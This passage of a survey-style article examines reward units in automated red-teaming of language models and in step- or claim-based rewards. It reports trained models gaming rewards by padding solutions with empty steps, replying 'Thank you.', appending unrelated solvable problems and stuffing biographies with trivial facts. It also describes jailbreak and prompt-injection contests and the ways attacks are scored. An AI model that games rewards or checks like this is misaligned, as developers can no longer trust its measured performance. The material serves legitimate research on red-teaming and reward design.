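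In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect at OpenAI, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. They converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured diversity by how much the embeddings differed. Zero diversity would mean that all the attacks were the same.

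| How the attacker was prepared | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reward for success | 96% | 0.02 |
| Success plus a novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 |
| Separate goals plus a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 |

Two studies from November 2026 followed the narrowing during training. In Tava (2026), *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests before every update. A success earned *r* = 1 and a failure 0, and training weighted each attack by

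*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The successes get the same weight whether they are four different attacks or four versions of the same attack.

Tava measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its value before training in three runs, while the share of requests on which the first attempt succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

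In the follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of the narrowing. The ratio fell to 0.55 when the target was also trained to refuse successful attacks and to 0.52 when the target never changed, so the narrowing did not depend on the target closing off other options. Halving the attacker's learning rate gave a ratio of 0.71.

In the first two of these settings, at least 80% of the final attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings succeeded about half the time, 10 to 13 percentage points less often than those with the common opening. A developer would want to know about those attacks too, but the attacker had nearly stopped producing them. The success-only reward is the likely cause, but the study doesn't prove it, because Tava ran each setting only once and never changed the reward.

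### A bonus for distance from earlier attacks

The most direct remedy is to pay extra for novelty. Hong and colleagues trained the attacker to maximise the average of

*R*(*y*) − β*D* − λ₀ log π(*x*) + λ₁*B*₁(*x*) + λ₂*B*₂(*x*).

Here π(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt *x*, so the third term pays more for unlikely prompts. *B*₁ falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with earlier ones, and *B*₂ compares meanings:

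*B*₂(*x*) = −Σ sim(*x*, *x*′), summed over all earlier prompts *x*′.

The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 for identical prompts. Each repetition adds another term close to 1 to the sum, so an attack loses value as the attacker reuses it, much as the bonus in count-based exploration shrinks with each visit.

These bonuses increased diversity without reducing success when the task was to make a small language model produce toxic text. They did worse in OpenAI's comparison, where success also varied widely between runs. Beutel and colleagues add that the attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

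*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested a penalty on an attack's average similarity to a reference set. The penalty slightly reduced success on the kinds of task used in training, but it increased success on unfamiliar tasks and made the successful attacks more varied. With some training settings, it also made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

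An average can also hide a copy. Suppose the record contains 100 earlier attacks, and a new attack has a similarity of 0.2 to all of them. An exact copy of one of the 100 has a similarity of 1 to that one and 0.2 to the rest, so its average is 0.208. The penalty barely distinguishes the two. Beutel and colleagues compare each attack with its closest predecessor instead:

*R*_new(*x*) = 1 − max sim(*x*, *x*′).

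This gives the copy 0 and the new attack 0.8.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) identified another problem, which is that the reward for new meanings stops changing much as training goes on. Its solution is to have the attacker keep harmfulness above a required level rather than maximise it, so that training can concentrate on novelty. That seems sensible when any response above that level is a failure the developer wants to fix.

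### A separate goal for each attempt

Beutel and colleagues also gave each attempt its own goal, with a matching question for the judge. One attempt might aim for instructions on laundering money and the next for instructions on stealing a car. An attacker can't meet both goals with the same prompt. The full reward is a product:

*R* = *R*_success × *R*_example × *R*_new × *R*_length.

*R*_example rewards the first attempt at each goal for staying close to a sample prompt, and *R*_new applies to later attempts at the same goal. Because the factors are multiplied, an attacker can't make up for a zero on one by doing well on another. A perfect copy of a successful attack scores 1 for success and 0 for novelty, while another attack might score 0.5 for each. Adding the scores would give both attacks a 1, but multiplying them gives the copy 0 and the other attack 0.25.

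The goals help only if the judge requires attacks to meet them. In the test shown in the table, half of the success score came from the goal and half from a general measure of harmfulness. Training mostly raised the harmfulness part. When only the goals counted, the attackers succeeded at most 15% of the time.

The goals worked better in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the target reads, such as a web page. Success in this test depended only on the goal. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time. Their diversity was 0.20 or 0.21, close to the 0.23 of an untrained attacker, which succeeded only 2% of the time.

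### A grid that keeps the best attack in each cell

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) sorts attacks into a grid, whose axes might be the type of harm and the style of attack. It uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites. As *DéjàQ* (2026), which applies the algorithm to writing training questions, states the rule, a new entry *x*′ replaces the current entry *x* in its cell only if *f*(*x*′) > *f*(*x*), where *f* is the quality score. An empty cell accepts any entry. The worth of the whole grid is then

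*W* = Σ (best *f* in each cell).

These systems use the grid to guide a search, but the grid could also set payments if each attack earned the amount by which it raised *W*. An attack scoring 0.70 in an empty cell would earn 0.70, a variant scoring 0.75 in the same cell would earn another 0.05, and a hundred more variants scoring 0.75 there would earn nothing. As with other marginal payments, splitting an attack into variants within a cell would not increase the total payment.

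The choice of cells then determines what counts as one unit. If cells are divided by type of harm, one template that works for ten types fills ten cells. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels cells by strategy and encoding instead of evolving the prompt text directly, which should bring the count closer to the number of causes. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by how similar their text is, so nobody has to list the categories in advance. But this can put two wordings of the same attack in different groups.

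*RainbowPlus* (2025) objects that keeping one attack per cell discards others that might have led to better ones, so it keeps every attack that scores above a threshold. This may help the search, but rewarding every attack kept would bring back a fixed reward per attack within each cell.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) changes the aim of training. The attacker learns to write each prompt with probability

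*p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*,

where *Z* is the total reward of all possible prompts. If there were only three attacks, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they would make up 45%, 40% and 15% of the output. A designer can raise the rewards to a power to favour the strongest attacks. With a power of 10, the shares become about 76%, 24% and almost nothing, which illustrates why the results can be very sensitive to this setting.

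*Z* is hard to estimate because nobody can list every prompt. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid it by comparing attacks in pairs. Dividing one probability by another cancels *Z*, which leaves the condition

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*′) = log *R*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*′).

They also filter out unreliable rewards, because noise in the judge's scores speeds up the collapse onto a few attacks.

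Even perfect proportional sampling favors weaknesses that can be attacked with more wordings, because the formula spreads attempts over prompts. Suppose one weakness has 98 effective wordings and another has two, all with the same reward. The attacker will then aim 98% of its attempts at the first.

### When a new wording is a new weakness

Training can also exploit the measure of difference that any novelty bonus depends on. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily appear more diverse by adding arbitrary text to its prompts. To discourage this, they added *R*_length, which penalises long attacks. An attacker can also earn the reward by fooling the judge, without making the target do anything harmful.

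Counting shared words is a poor way to detect narrowing. In Tava's runs, overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed, while the average distance between embeddings fell by about half in two of the three settings. A bonus for unusual wording could therefore have given full reward to attacks that were converging on one pattern. Embedding distance was a better measure, but it is also affected by the length of the attacks. Adjusting for their growing length raised the 0.55 ratio to 0.68.

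Embeddings also reflect subject matter, so the same trick may look like two when it is used for fraud and for weapons. Beutel and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the part of each embedding that the goals explain and measuring novelty on the remainder. With this version of the reward, diversity of style rose from 0.38 to 0.48, while success fell from 86% to 79%.

A stricter test would adapt the fix test for software bugs. Developers could train a copy of the target to resist one group of attacks and check which other attacks still work. Those that stop working probably exploited the same weakness. The test is less precise than it is for software because training can change many behaviours at once. If it made the model refuse everything, all the attacks would fail and appear to exploit the same weakness.

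A contest run by Microsoft and others used a cheaper rule. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe how its second phase blocked successful attacks from the first phase, along with their paraphrases. For each sentence *s* on the blocklist, a language model wrote paraphrases, and the organisers took the largest distance between *s* and any of them as the threshold θ. In effect, a new sentence *s*′ passed only if

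*d*(*s*′, *s*) > θ for every blocked sentence *s*.

Each sentence gets its own threshold because some sentences can be reworded more than others without changing their meaning. The method catches rewordings like those the language model wrote, but it may miss the same idea when a person expresses it very differently.

Attacks are hard to group even after a contest ends. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest with 8,648 successful attacks, counted after removing only exact copies aimed at the same model in the same scenario. When the researchers linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8, they found a cluster of 63 that were nearly identical. One participant wrote all 63, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

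That cluster could count as 63 successes, 21 vulnerable scenarios or one template. A company deciding which of its products to protect first needs the 21 scenarios, but a researcher looking for the underlying flaw probably learns more from treating the cluster as one template. Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear how best to remove duplicates when a participant keeps using one strategy, and they left such attempts in their analysis.

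### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming results are usually summarized by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. As OpenAI's table shows, this rate can reach 96% even when the attacks are almost all the same. It can also mislead people who use it to compare models or methods.

The first problem is how many tries count as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method had a rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each question and counted the question as a success if the most promising response was harmful. The second got only one. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is

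1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 a set of supposedly harmful questions, unaltered, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the questions, at least one response was judged harmful. The best specialised attack in an earlier study scored 88% with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge.

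Judges make mistakes as well. If a share α of attacks really succeed, the expected success rate is

*t*α + *u*(1 − α),

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *u* is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose half the attacks on each of two models succeed. With *t* = 0.90 and *u* = 0.30, the first model's measured rate is 60%. With *t* = 0.76 and *u* = 0.16, the second's is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the first looks much less safe.

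Researchers also disagree about what should count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how papers' definitions differ and how this affects their results. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten questions about political activities in a widely used test set clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

Even if 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1%, since at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies such rare model failures and how much evidence it takes to rule them out. If the 300 attacks are variants of one template, they are not independent, and their failure is weak evidence about other attacks.

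In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The success rate per attempt depends on how many weak attempts participants made. The scenario rate counts each scenario at most once, so it is harder to inflate with variants of a successful attack, though it can only rise as people make more attempts.

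### What contests and laboratories pay for

Contests with human attackers use several different units. In HackAPrompt, described by Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, an entry contained one prompt for each of ten challenges. A successful prompt of length *L* scored

difficulty × (100,000 − *L*),

and twice as much if it worked on ChatGPT. A second successful prompt for the same challenge earned nothing extra, so participants had a reason to refine the one they had. Prompts became shorter towards the deadline, probably for this reason. The organisers still collected more than 600,000 prompts, but most were trials that earned no points.

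LLMail-Inject had 40 levels in its main phase, each combining a scenario, a target model and a defence. A team scored once per level, and its score was

max(0.75, 0.95^*k*) × 0.85^*n*,

where *k* is the number of teams that had solved the level earlier and *n* is the total number that solved it. A level with one solver was worth 0.85 points. With ten solvers, the first team got about 0.20 points and the last about 0.15. This made hard levels much more attractive than easy ones, while the small bonus for speed gave later teams a reason to keep trying. But a team could still score on several levels with the same email if it worked on all of them.

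Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, each participant could score one success, or "break", for each combination of model and scenario. One prize pool paid an equal share for each break, so $15,000 divided among 3,000 breaks would pay $5 each.

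This rule stops people from collecting twice for the same combination, but rewards them for reusing an attack on other combinations. One template in the study worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Google models, and in 33% on each of two others. If those shares apply to all 44 scenarios, the template would count for about 96 breaks. Gray Swan reports that one contestant tied for first with 924 breaks and placed fourth on speed. Since 924 is 44 × 21, the leaders had probably broken every scenario on 21 models, so they could not be ranked by count.

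Gray Swan also offered a smaller prize for examples of models refusing harmless requests. It counted these more strictly than breaks, since each participant's examples had to be "meaningfully distinct" from one another, regardless of model or scenario. Applying that rule to breaks would have prevented payment for reused templates, but judges would have had to compare thousands of attacks. The rule would also have given participants less reason to find out how widely an attack works, which is useful to know.

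Some AI companies pay for breadth directly. In 2025, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get past its safeguards on all eight questions in a test, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on every question. That year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to pass all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to pass all ten using several attacks.

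Under these rules, variants earn nothing, and one general attack is worth more than a collection of narrow ones. This suits a company worried about someone who needs answers to a long series of dangerous questions. But a person who gets answers to only seven of eight questions earns nothing, and so has a reason not to report this while working on the eighth, like a bug hunter holding back one part of a chain.

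## Language models rewarded per step or per claim

A language model rewarded for each correct step of its reasoning usually determines where one step ends and the next begins. This gives it more control over the unit being counted than a model that attacks other models has. The attacking model can reuse one trick in new words, but its developers still define what counts as an attack.

### How a process reward model scores a solution

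A process reward model is a second language model that scores each step of a solution, typically close to 1 if the step looks correct and close to 0 if it doesn't. Developers train it on solutions with labelled steps, but human labels are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most widely used collection took 800,000 labels to cover just 12,000 mathematics problems.

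Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled steps automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had a model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. An empty step would often pass this test, since the model is about as likely to reach the right answer after it as before.

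The designer then has to turn the step scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ into a reward, for instance by adding them, averaging them or taking the lowest. Adding them in effect rewards every step, whatever it contributes.

### Summed scores and empty steps

Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Before training, it solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a standard test. Training with a reward for correct final answers raised this to 30.6%. When they added the sum of the step scores to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and dropped further with later passes.

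The model had learned to write many steps that did nothing. In one case, the problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The first five steps were only headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", but scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each. The model then kept adding steps of a single word or symbol. The last few scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total reward, which reached 146.42. A step can score at most 1 point, so the solution had well over a hundred steps. A correct answer earned 5 points in these experiments, only slightly more than the five headings together.

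This is mostly padding, because the extra steps don't divide up any real work. It is also direct evidence that a model can learn from training to inflate a count without being told to.

Two common remedies, a length penalty and averaging the scores, did not reliably help. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and added nonsense steps, repeated a middle step or repeated the last sentence. With a length penalty, solutions with nonsense or repeated steps could still earn more than the originals. Averaging also failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times, probably because repeating a high-scoring passage raises the average.

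### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that limit the total. Under the first, Clip, the designer chooses a threshold η and pays step *k*

min(*s*ₖ − η, 0).

Each step earns at most zero, so the total can't exceed zero. Adding a good step leaves the total unchanged, and adding a poor one lowers it. The incentive to write anything comes from the separate reward for a correct answer.

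Under the second rule, Delta, each step earns its own score minus the score of the next step:

*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁.

The second-to-last step's reward is its full score, and the last step's reward is zero. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in marginal payments, and the total is *s*₁, which is at most 1 for any number of steps. The rewards from step *k* onwards likewise add up to *s*ₖ, so training credits each step with only its own score, not those of later steps.

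The table uses scores from the sequence problem to show how the rules differ. It compares the five headings alone with the same five followed by three of the empty steps, whose scores were 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13.

| Rule | Five headings | With three empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Clip, with η = 0.9 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lowest score | 0.93 | 0.12 |

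Only the sum rewards the extra steps here. The other rules limit what a model can gain by adding steps. But none of the rules makes the score of each step more accurate, so none corrects for the high scores that the process reward model gave to the empty headings.

Clip also creates a small incentive to merge steps. With a threshold of 0.9, two steps that each score 0.8 lose 0.2 in total, but merging them into one step with the same score reduces the loss to 0.1.

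Both rules prevented the collapse in training. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when only correct answers were rewarded. The step scores therefore no longer did harm, but they raised accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Gao and colleagues saw similarly small gains on most of the other models they tried, and a slight loss on one.

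### How a ratio led to step inflation

Rahman and colleagues used a process reward model that explains its judgement of each step and ends with a verdict *y*, which is 1 if it considers the answer correct and 0 if not. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which marked the start and end of each of its own steps, and compared several rewards. One of them was

0.4(*k*/*n*) + 0.6*y*,

where *k* of the *n* steps are judged correct.

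A solution without mistakes earns the full 0.4 whether it has five steps or fifty, but when a solution contains both correct and wrong steps, splitting the correct ones raises the reward. With four correct steps and one wrong one, *k*/*n* is 0.80. If the model splits the four correct steps into sixteen, the ratio becomes 16/17, or 0.94, and the reward rises by about 0.056. Merging wrong steps also raises the reward. For example, if a solution has four correct steps and two wrong ones, combining the wrong ones into a single step raises the ratio from 4/6 to 4/5.

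The training method magnified the small gain of 0.056. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the algorithm subtracted the mean of their rewards and divided by the standard deviation, as in Tava's red-teaming runs. Suppose all 16 fail, with half earning 0.32 and the other half, which split their correct steps, earning 0.376. Their adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. Wrong and right answers would receive the same values if half the attempts had succeeded and *y* were the whole reward. On problems that the model can't yet solve, splitting steps can therefore affect training as strongly as finding the answer would.

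During training, the reward and the average number of steps rose together. Rahman and colleagues compare the model's solutions to one problem at two stages of training. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model reached the correct answer of 70 both times, but it took 19 steps early in training and 39 later. Converting the two numbers to base 10 took two steps in the earlier solution and nine in the later one, including a step in which the model noted only that 17 is written in base *b*.

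If the process reward model accepted every step, both versions earned full marks and splitting gained nothing on this problem. The language model had probably learned a general habit of splitting steps, which raises its score on problems where it makes mistakes. The longer solution also contains an error that the shorter one lacks. It lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. A strict grader would mark that step wrong, but with 38 other steps correct, the mistake would lower the score by only 0.01.

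This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that used the process reward model's judgements. Rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy to 41.1% on three sets of competition problems. The best result, 44.0%, came from a method that reinforces only the correct steps of a successful solution and penalises only the wrong steps of a failed one. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, that method also led to ever longer solutions. The process reward model judged them poorly and marked few steps wrong, so the method lost most of its effect.

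A reward based on the process reward model's overall verdict on a solution does not depend on the number of steps, though judgements of individual steps still help the model reach that verdict. Training with this reward gave 47.4% accuracy across six tests, compared with 43.9% for training on the true answers. But the reward needed strict format rules. Without them, the model being trained learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it gave a wrong answer about someone's walking time, then multiplied a matrix by −½ and received the full reward.

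### How dividing by the number of steps led to one-step solutions

Another reward, taken from earlier work, gives each step 1/*n* if it is correct and −1/*n* if it is wrong, where *n* is the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues found that, without a penalty to prevent it, the model learned to put its whole solution in a single step. They attribute this to dividing by *n*, since a single correct step receives 1 while each of ten correct steps receives only 0.1.

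That explanation is incomplete, because the ten steps together also earn 1. Splitting the reward becomes harmful when the algorithm subtracts the average reward of all steps in all attempts. Suppose one attempt solves a problem in one step and another in four, all of them correct. The five step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the single step a value of +2 and each of the others −0.5. Training also credits each step with the values of the steps after it, so the first of the four steps ends up at −2. Training therefore encourages the one-step solution and discourages the four-step one, although they are equally good.

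The check on each step also failed. The process reward model still treated the single block as several steps, but the first step was usually correct, so the language model still received a positive reward for the whole block.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran into the same problem with a different reward. When they subtracted the average step score from every step, solutions with more steps lost more, and the model eventually wrote one very long step. They avoided this by spreading the subtraction over a fixed length of text, regardless of how the model divided its solution.

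### Scoring a solution by its worst step

The main proposal of Cheng and colleagues is to reward a solution according to its lowest step score,

min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ).

A solution can be rewarded according to its lowest-scoring step. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, and developers already used the lowest score to choose among finished solutions. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so padding can't increase the reward. The reward also stays within the range of a single step's score. During training, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive nothing.

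A failed solution of nine steps illustrates the difference. The first three steps planned the work and the other six did the calculations, with errors. Adding up scores gave the planning steps values between +0.82 and +2.54 and every calculation step a negative value, so training would have encouraged the model to plan and discouraged it from calculating. The worst-step rule gave all nine steps negative values, with the largest penalty on the first error.

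In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximated the minimum with a weighted sum that gives low scores much more weight. This brings back a slight reward for padding when scores are close together. With their settings, a step scoring 0.5 and one scoring 0.6 give a total of about 0.53, while a step scoring 0.5 and ten scoring 0.6 give about 0.58. Adding more steps that score 0.6 can never raise the total above 0.6.

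Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. With the worst-step rule, the model's average accuracy on five tests rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, though, and training on step scores alone always went wrong eventually. In one run this happened at update 270, when the step-based reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

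By then the model was writing only replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." instead of solutions. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite opening scored well because it contained no mistake, even though no solution followed. The worst-step rule may also favour short answers in general. If each step has a 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, compared with 5% for a one-step solution.

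Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems made training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. A model that outputs only "Thank you." gets no reward on those problems. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores on another model, training collapsed within five updates once long, repetitive answers began to pass the check on the final answer. Withholding rewards from obviously repetitive answers helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

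### When the model marks its own steps

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) divided a model's answers into steps at the "###" heading markers that the model usually put between parts of its reasoning. At least one marker appeared in 98.3% of answers. At each marker, a judge compared the answer so far with a reference solution and scored its progress. Each step after the first earned the change in score, *s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₋₁, and the first step earned the first score minus the last, *s*₁ − *s*ₙ. These rewards add up to zero for any number of steps, so a model can't raise the total by adding markers.

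After training, most of the markers had disappeared, and many answers had only one or none. Without markers, the judge can't score parts of an answer separately, and the rule gives the whole answer a reward of zero. The model's accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition still rose from 51.5% to 57.5%, but most of the detailed feedback that justified scoring steps was gone.

Xiang and colleagues mainly blame a separate rule that gave no reward to answers over the maximum length. The number of markers stayed much more varied in a run without that rule, but that run also used a different version of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. The reward formula may have contributed too. When an answer improves as it goes on, *s*₁ − *sₙ* is negative, which penalises the first part for the progress made after it. An answer without markers avoids that penalty.

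Whoever designs the reward can decide what counts as a step instead of leaving that to the model. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, used a program to cut the reasoning at sentences containing words such as "however", "so" and "wait", with a minimum distance between cuts. At each cut they had the model stop thinking and answer several times, and measured how often it was right. The reward for each step was the change in accuracy since the previous cut, so a step that left accuracy at 40% received no reward.

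Most steps change accuracy very little, so Yue and colleagues also gave each step a discounted share of the next large change. This makes the total depend on the number of steps again. Suppose accuracy jumps by 0.5 after three steps that changed nothing, and the discount is 0.9 per step. The step that causes the jump earns 0.5, and the three before it earn another 0.45, 0.41 and 0.36. A model could in principle earn more by adding idle steps before a breakthrough, though only up to a fixed number of them. The trained models don't seem to have done this, since they wrote much shorter solutions with about the same accuracy.

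### Raising factual precision with obvious truths

Developers also count claims. Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that a reference source supports. FActScore, a widely used version, uses a language model to break a biography into short claims and another model to check each one against Wikipedia.

The ratio has the same weakness as *k*/*n*. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 60%. If the writer adds 20 obviously true statements, such as that the subject was a person and had a career, precision rises to 80% although every error remains.

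Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, deliberately trained models to inflate their scores. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 54.0% on ordinary biographies, 83.0% after training on examples that stated only trivial facts, and 78.0% after training on repetitive examples. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by stating trivial facts. Because the models copied examples of bad writing, the experiment shows that the score can be inflated, but not that a model rewarded for it would discover how.

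Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before checking them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes most repetition. It also gives each claim a weight of

−log *P*(claim | obvious facts),

where *P* is the estimated probability of the claim for someone who knows only things like "this is a person". A claim that follows from the obvious facts has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero, and Core can drop it. Among the rest, it keeps the compatible set with the largest total weight. The logarithm makes the weights of independent claims add up, so cutting a sentence into two independent claims doesn't change its total weight.

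With the filter, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell below 1%. The filter relies on other models to estimate probabilities and recognise implications, and a model trained against it might learn to exploit those models' mistakes.

Summaries have the same problem. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. Adding harmless sentences without content to a summary raised its score on most of the measures, in some cases by more than switching to a more accurate summariser did. A general language model asked to judge the summary directly was least affected, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the model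 rated the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

### The effect of how text is cut into claims

Even for an honest text, factual precision depends on how claims are extracted from it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses a made-up sentence that calls the English mathematician Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. The sentence scores 0% if it is split into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", because both claims are false. It scores 50% if it is split into four claims, one for each description, because Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher but not French or a food critic. It scores 100% if the method extracts only "Babbage was a mathematician".

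Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people written by 12 language models and split them into claims with each of several methods. Depending on the method, the average number of claims that matched the original text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography, and the FActScores also changed. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

They recommend the method that extracts the most claims faithful to the original text, as long as the claims also look sound on inspection. Small claims make errors easier to locate, but the recommendation relies on a count, which a method could raise by extracting overlapping claims. Some of the methods already repeated one statement several times, adding a little more detail each time. Anyone training a model to extract claims would need to guard against this.

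### Training models on factual precision

A model can also raise its factual precision by leaving out claims it is less sure of. Suppose it is 95% sure of one fact about a person and 60% sure of each of nine others. Stating only the first makes the answer much less useful but gives an expected precision of 95%, compared with 63.5% for stating all ten.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that models trained directly on such scores tended to give less detailed or less relevant answers. They therefore combined rewards for precision, level of detail and relevance to the question. On average across six tests, their model's rate of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points and its answers became 23% more detailed.

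The reward for detail discourages omission, but if it depends on the number of supported claims, it also brings back an incentive to pad. Adding "she was a person" would then improve both the precision and detail scores. The relevance reward has to offset that gain, which it can do only if the judge gives useless claims a low score even when they are true and about the right person.

### Critics that find too many errors

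Developers also train models to find mistakes in other models' work. A model that earns a point for each real error it reports and loses nothing for false reports has an incentive to report everything it suspects, as does an agent in EVMBench's detection test.

The best-known example is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and compared critiques of it, and OpenAI then trained the critic on their preferences. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But its critiques also included nitpicks and bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent problems than the critic did alone, and caught about as many bugs.

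McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. They generated several critiques of the same code and selected one by its learned quality score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus yields critiques that find more bugs but contain more false alarms. The bonus is an explicit count-based reward, but the quality score limits its influence, and it applies only when choosing among finished critiques. Using it as a training reward would be riskier, since the critic could then learn to split one complaint across several passages.

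ProcessBench, which Rahman and colleagues used to test their process reward models, avoids counting complaints by allowing only one. A critic must identify the first wrong step of a solution or declare the solution correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A critic that always finds fault gets every correct solution wrong, so it scores zero however well it does on the flawed ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9, and the best of Rahman and colleagues' models scored 67.5. Reporting only the first error suits mathematics, where everything after it may be unreliable, but programmers usually want to know about every bug.

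In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic whose comments a second model used to revise a program. The critic's reward depended on whether the revision was correct. Splitting one comment into five doesn't increase this reward. Nitpicks don't increase it either, but they lower it only if they lead the second model to make a bad change.

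## How to design and test a reward unit

Suppose an AI agent searches the code of an online shop and finds three root causes. The first exposes card numbers, is worth 100 points to the shop's owner, and appears in one place. The second shows customers each other's orders, is worth 20 points, and appears in four places. The third puts too much technical detail into error messages, is worth 5 points, and appears in ten places. The arithmetic is the same whether the reward is money for the agent's operator or a score used in training.

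The agent can write 3 reports, one per cause, or 15, one per place. At $100 per report, it earns $300 or $1,500, although the company learns the same things either way. Of the extra $1,200, $900 comes from the error messages, the least important flaw.

### From the payer's aim to the smallest useful unit

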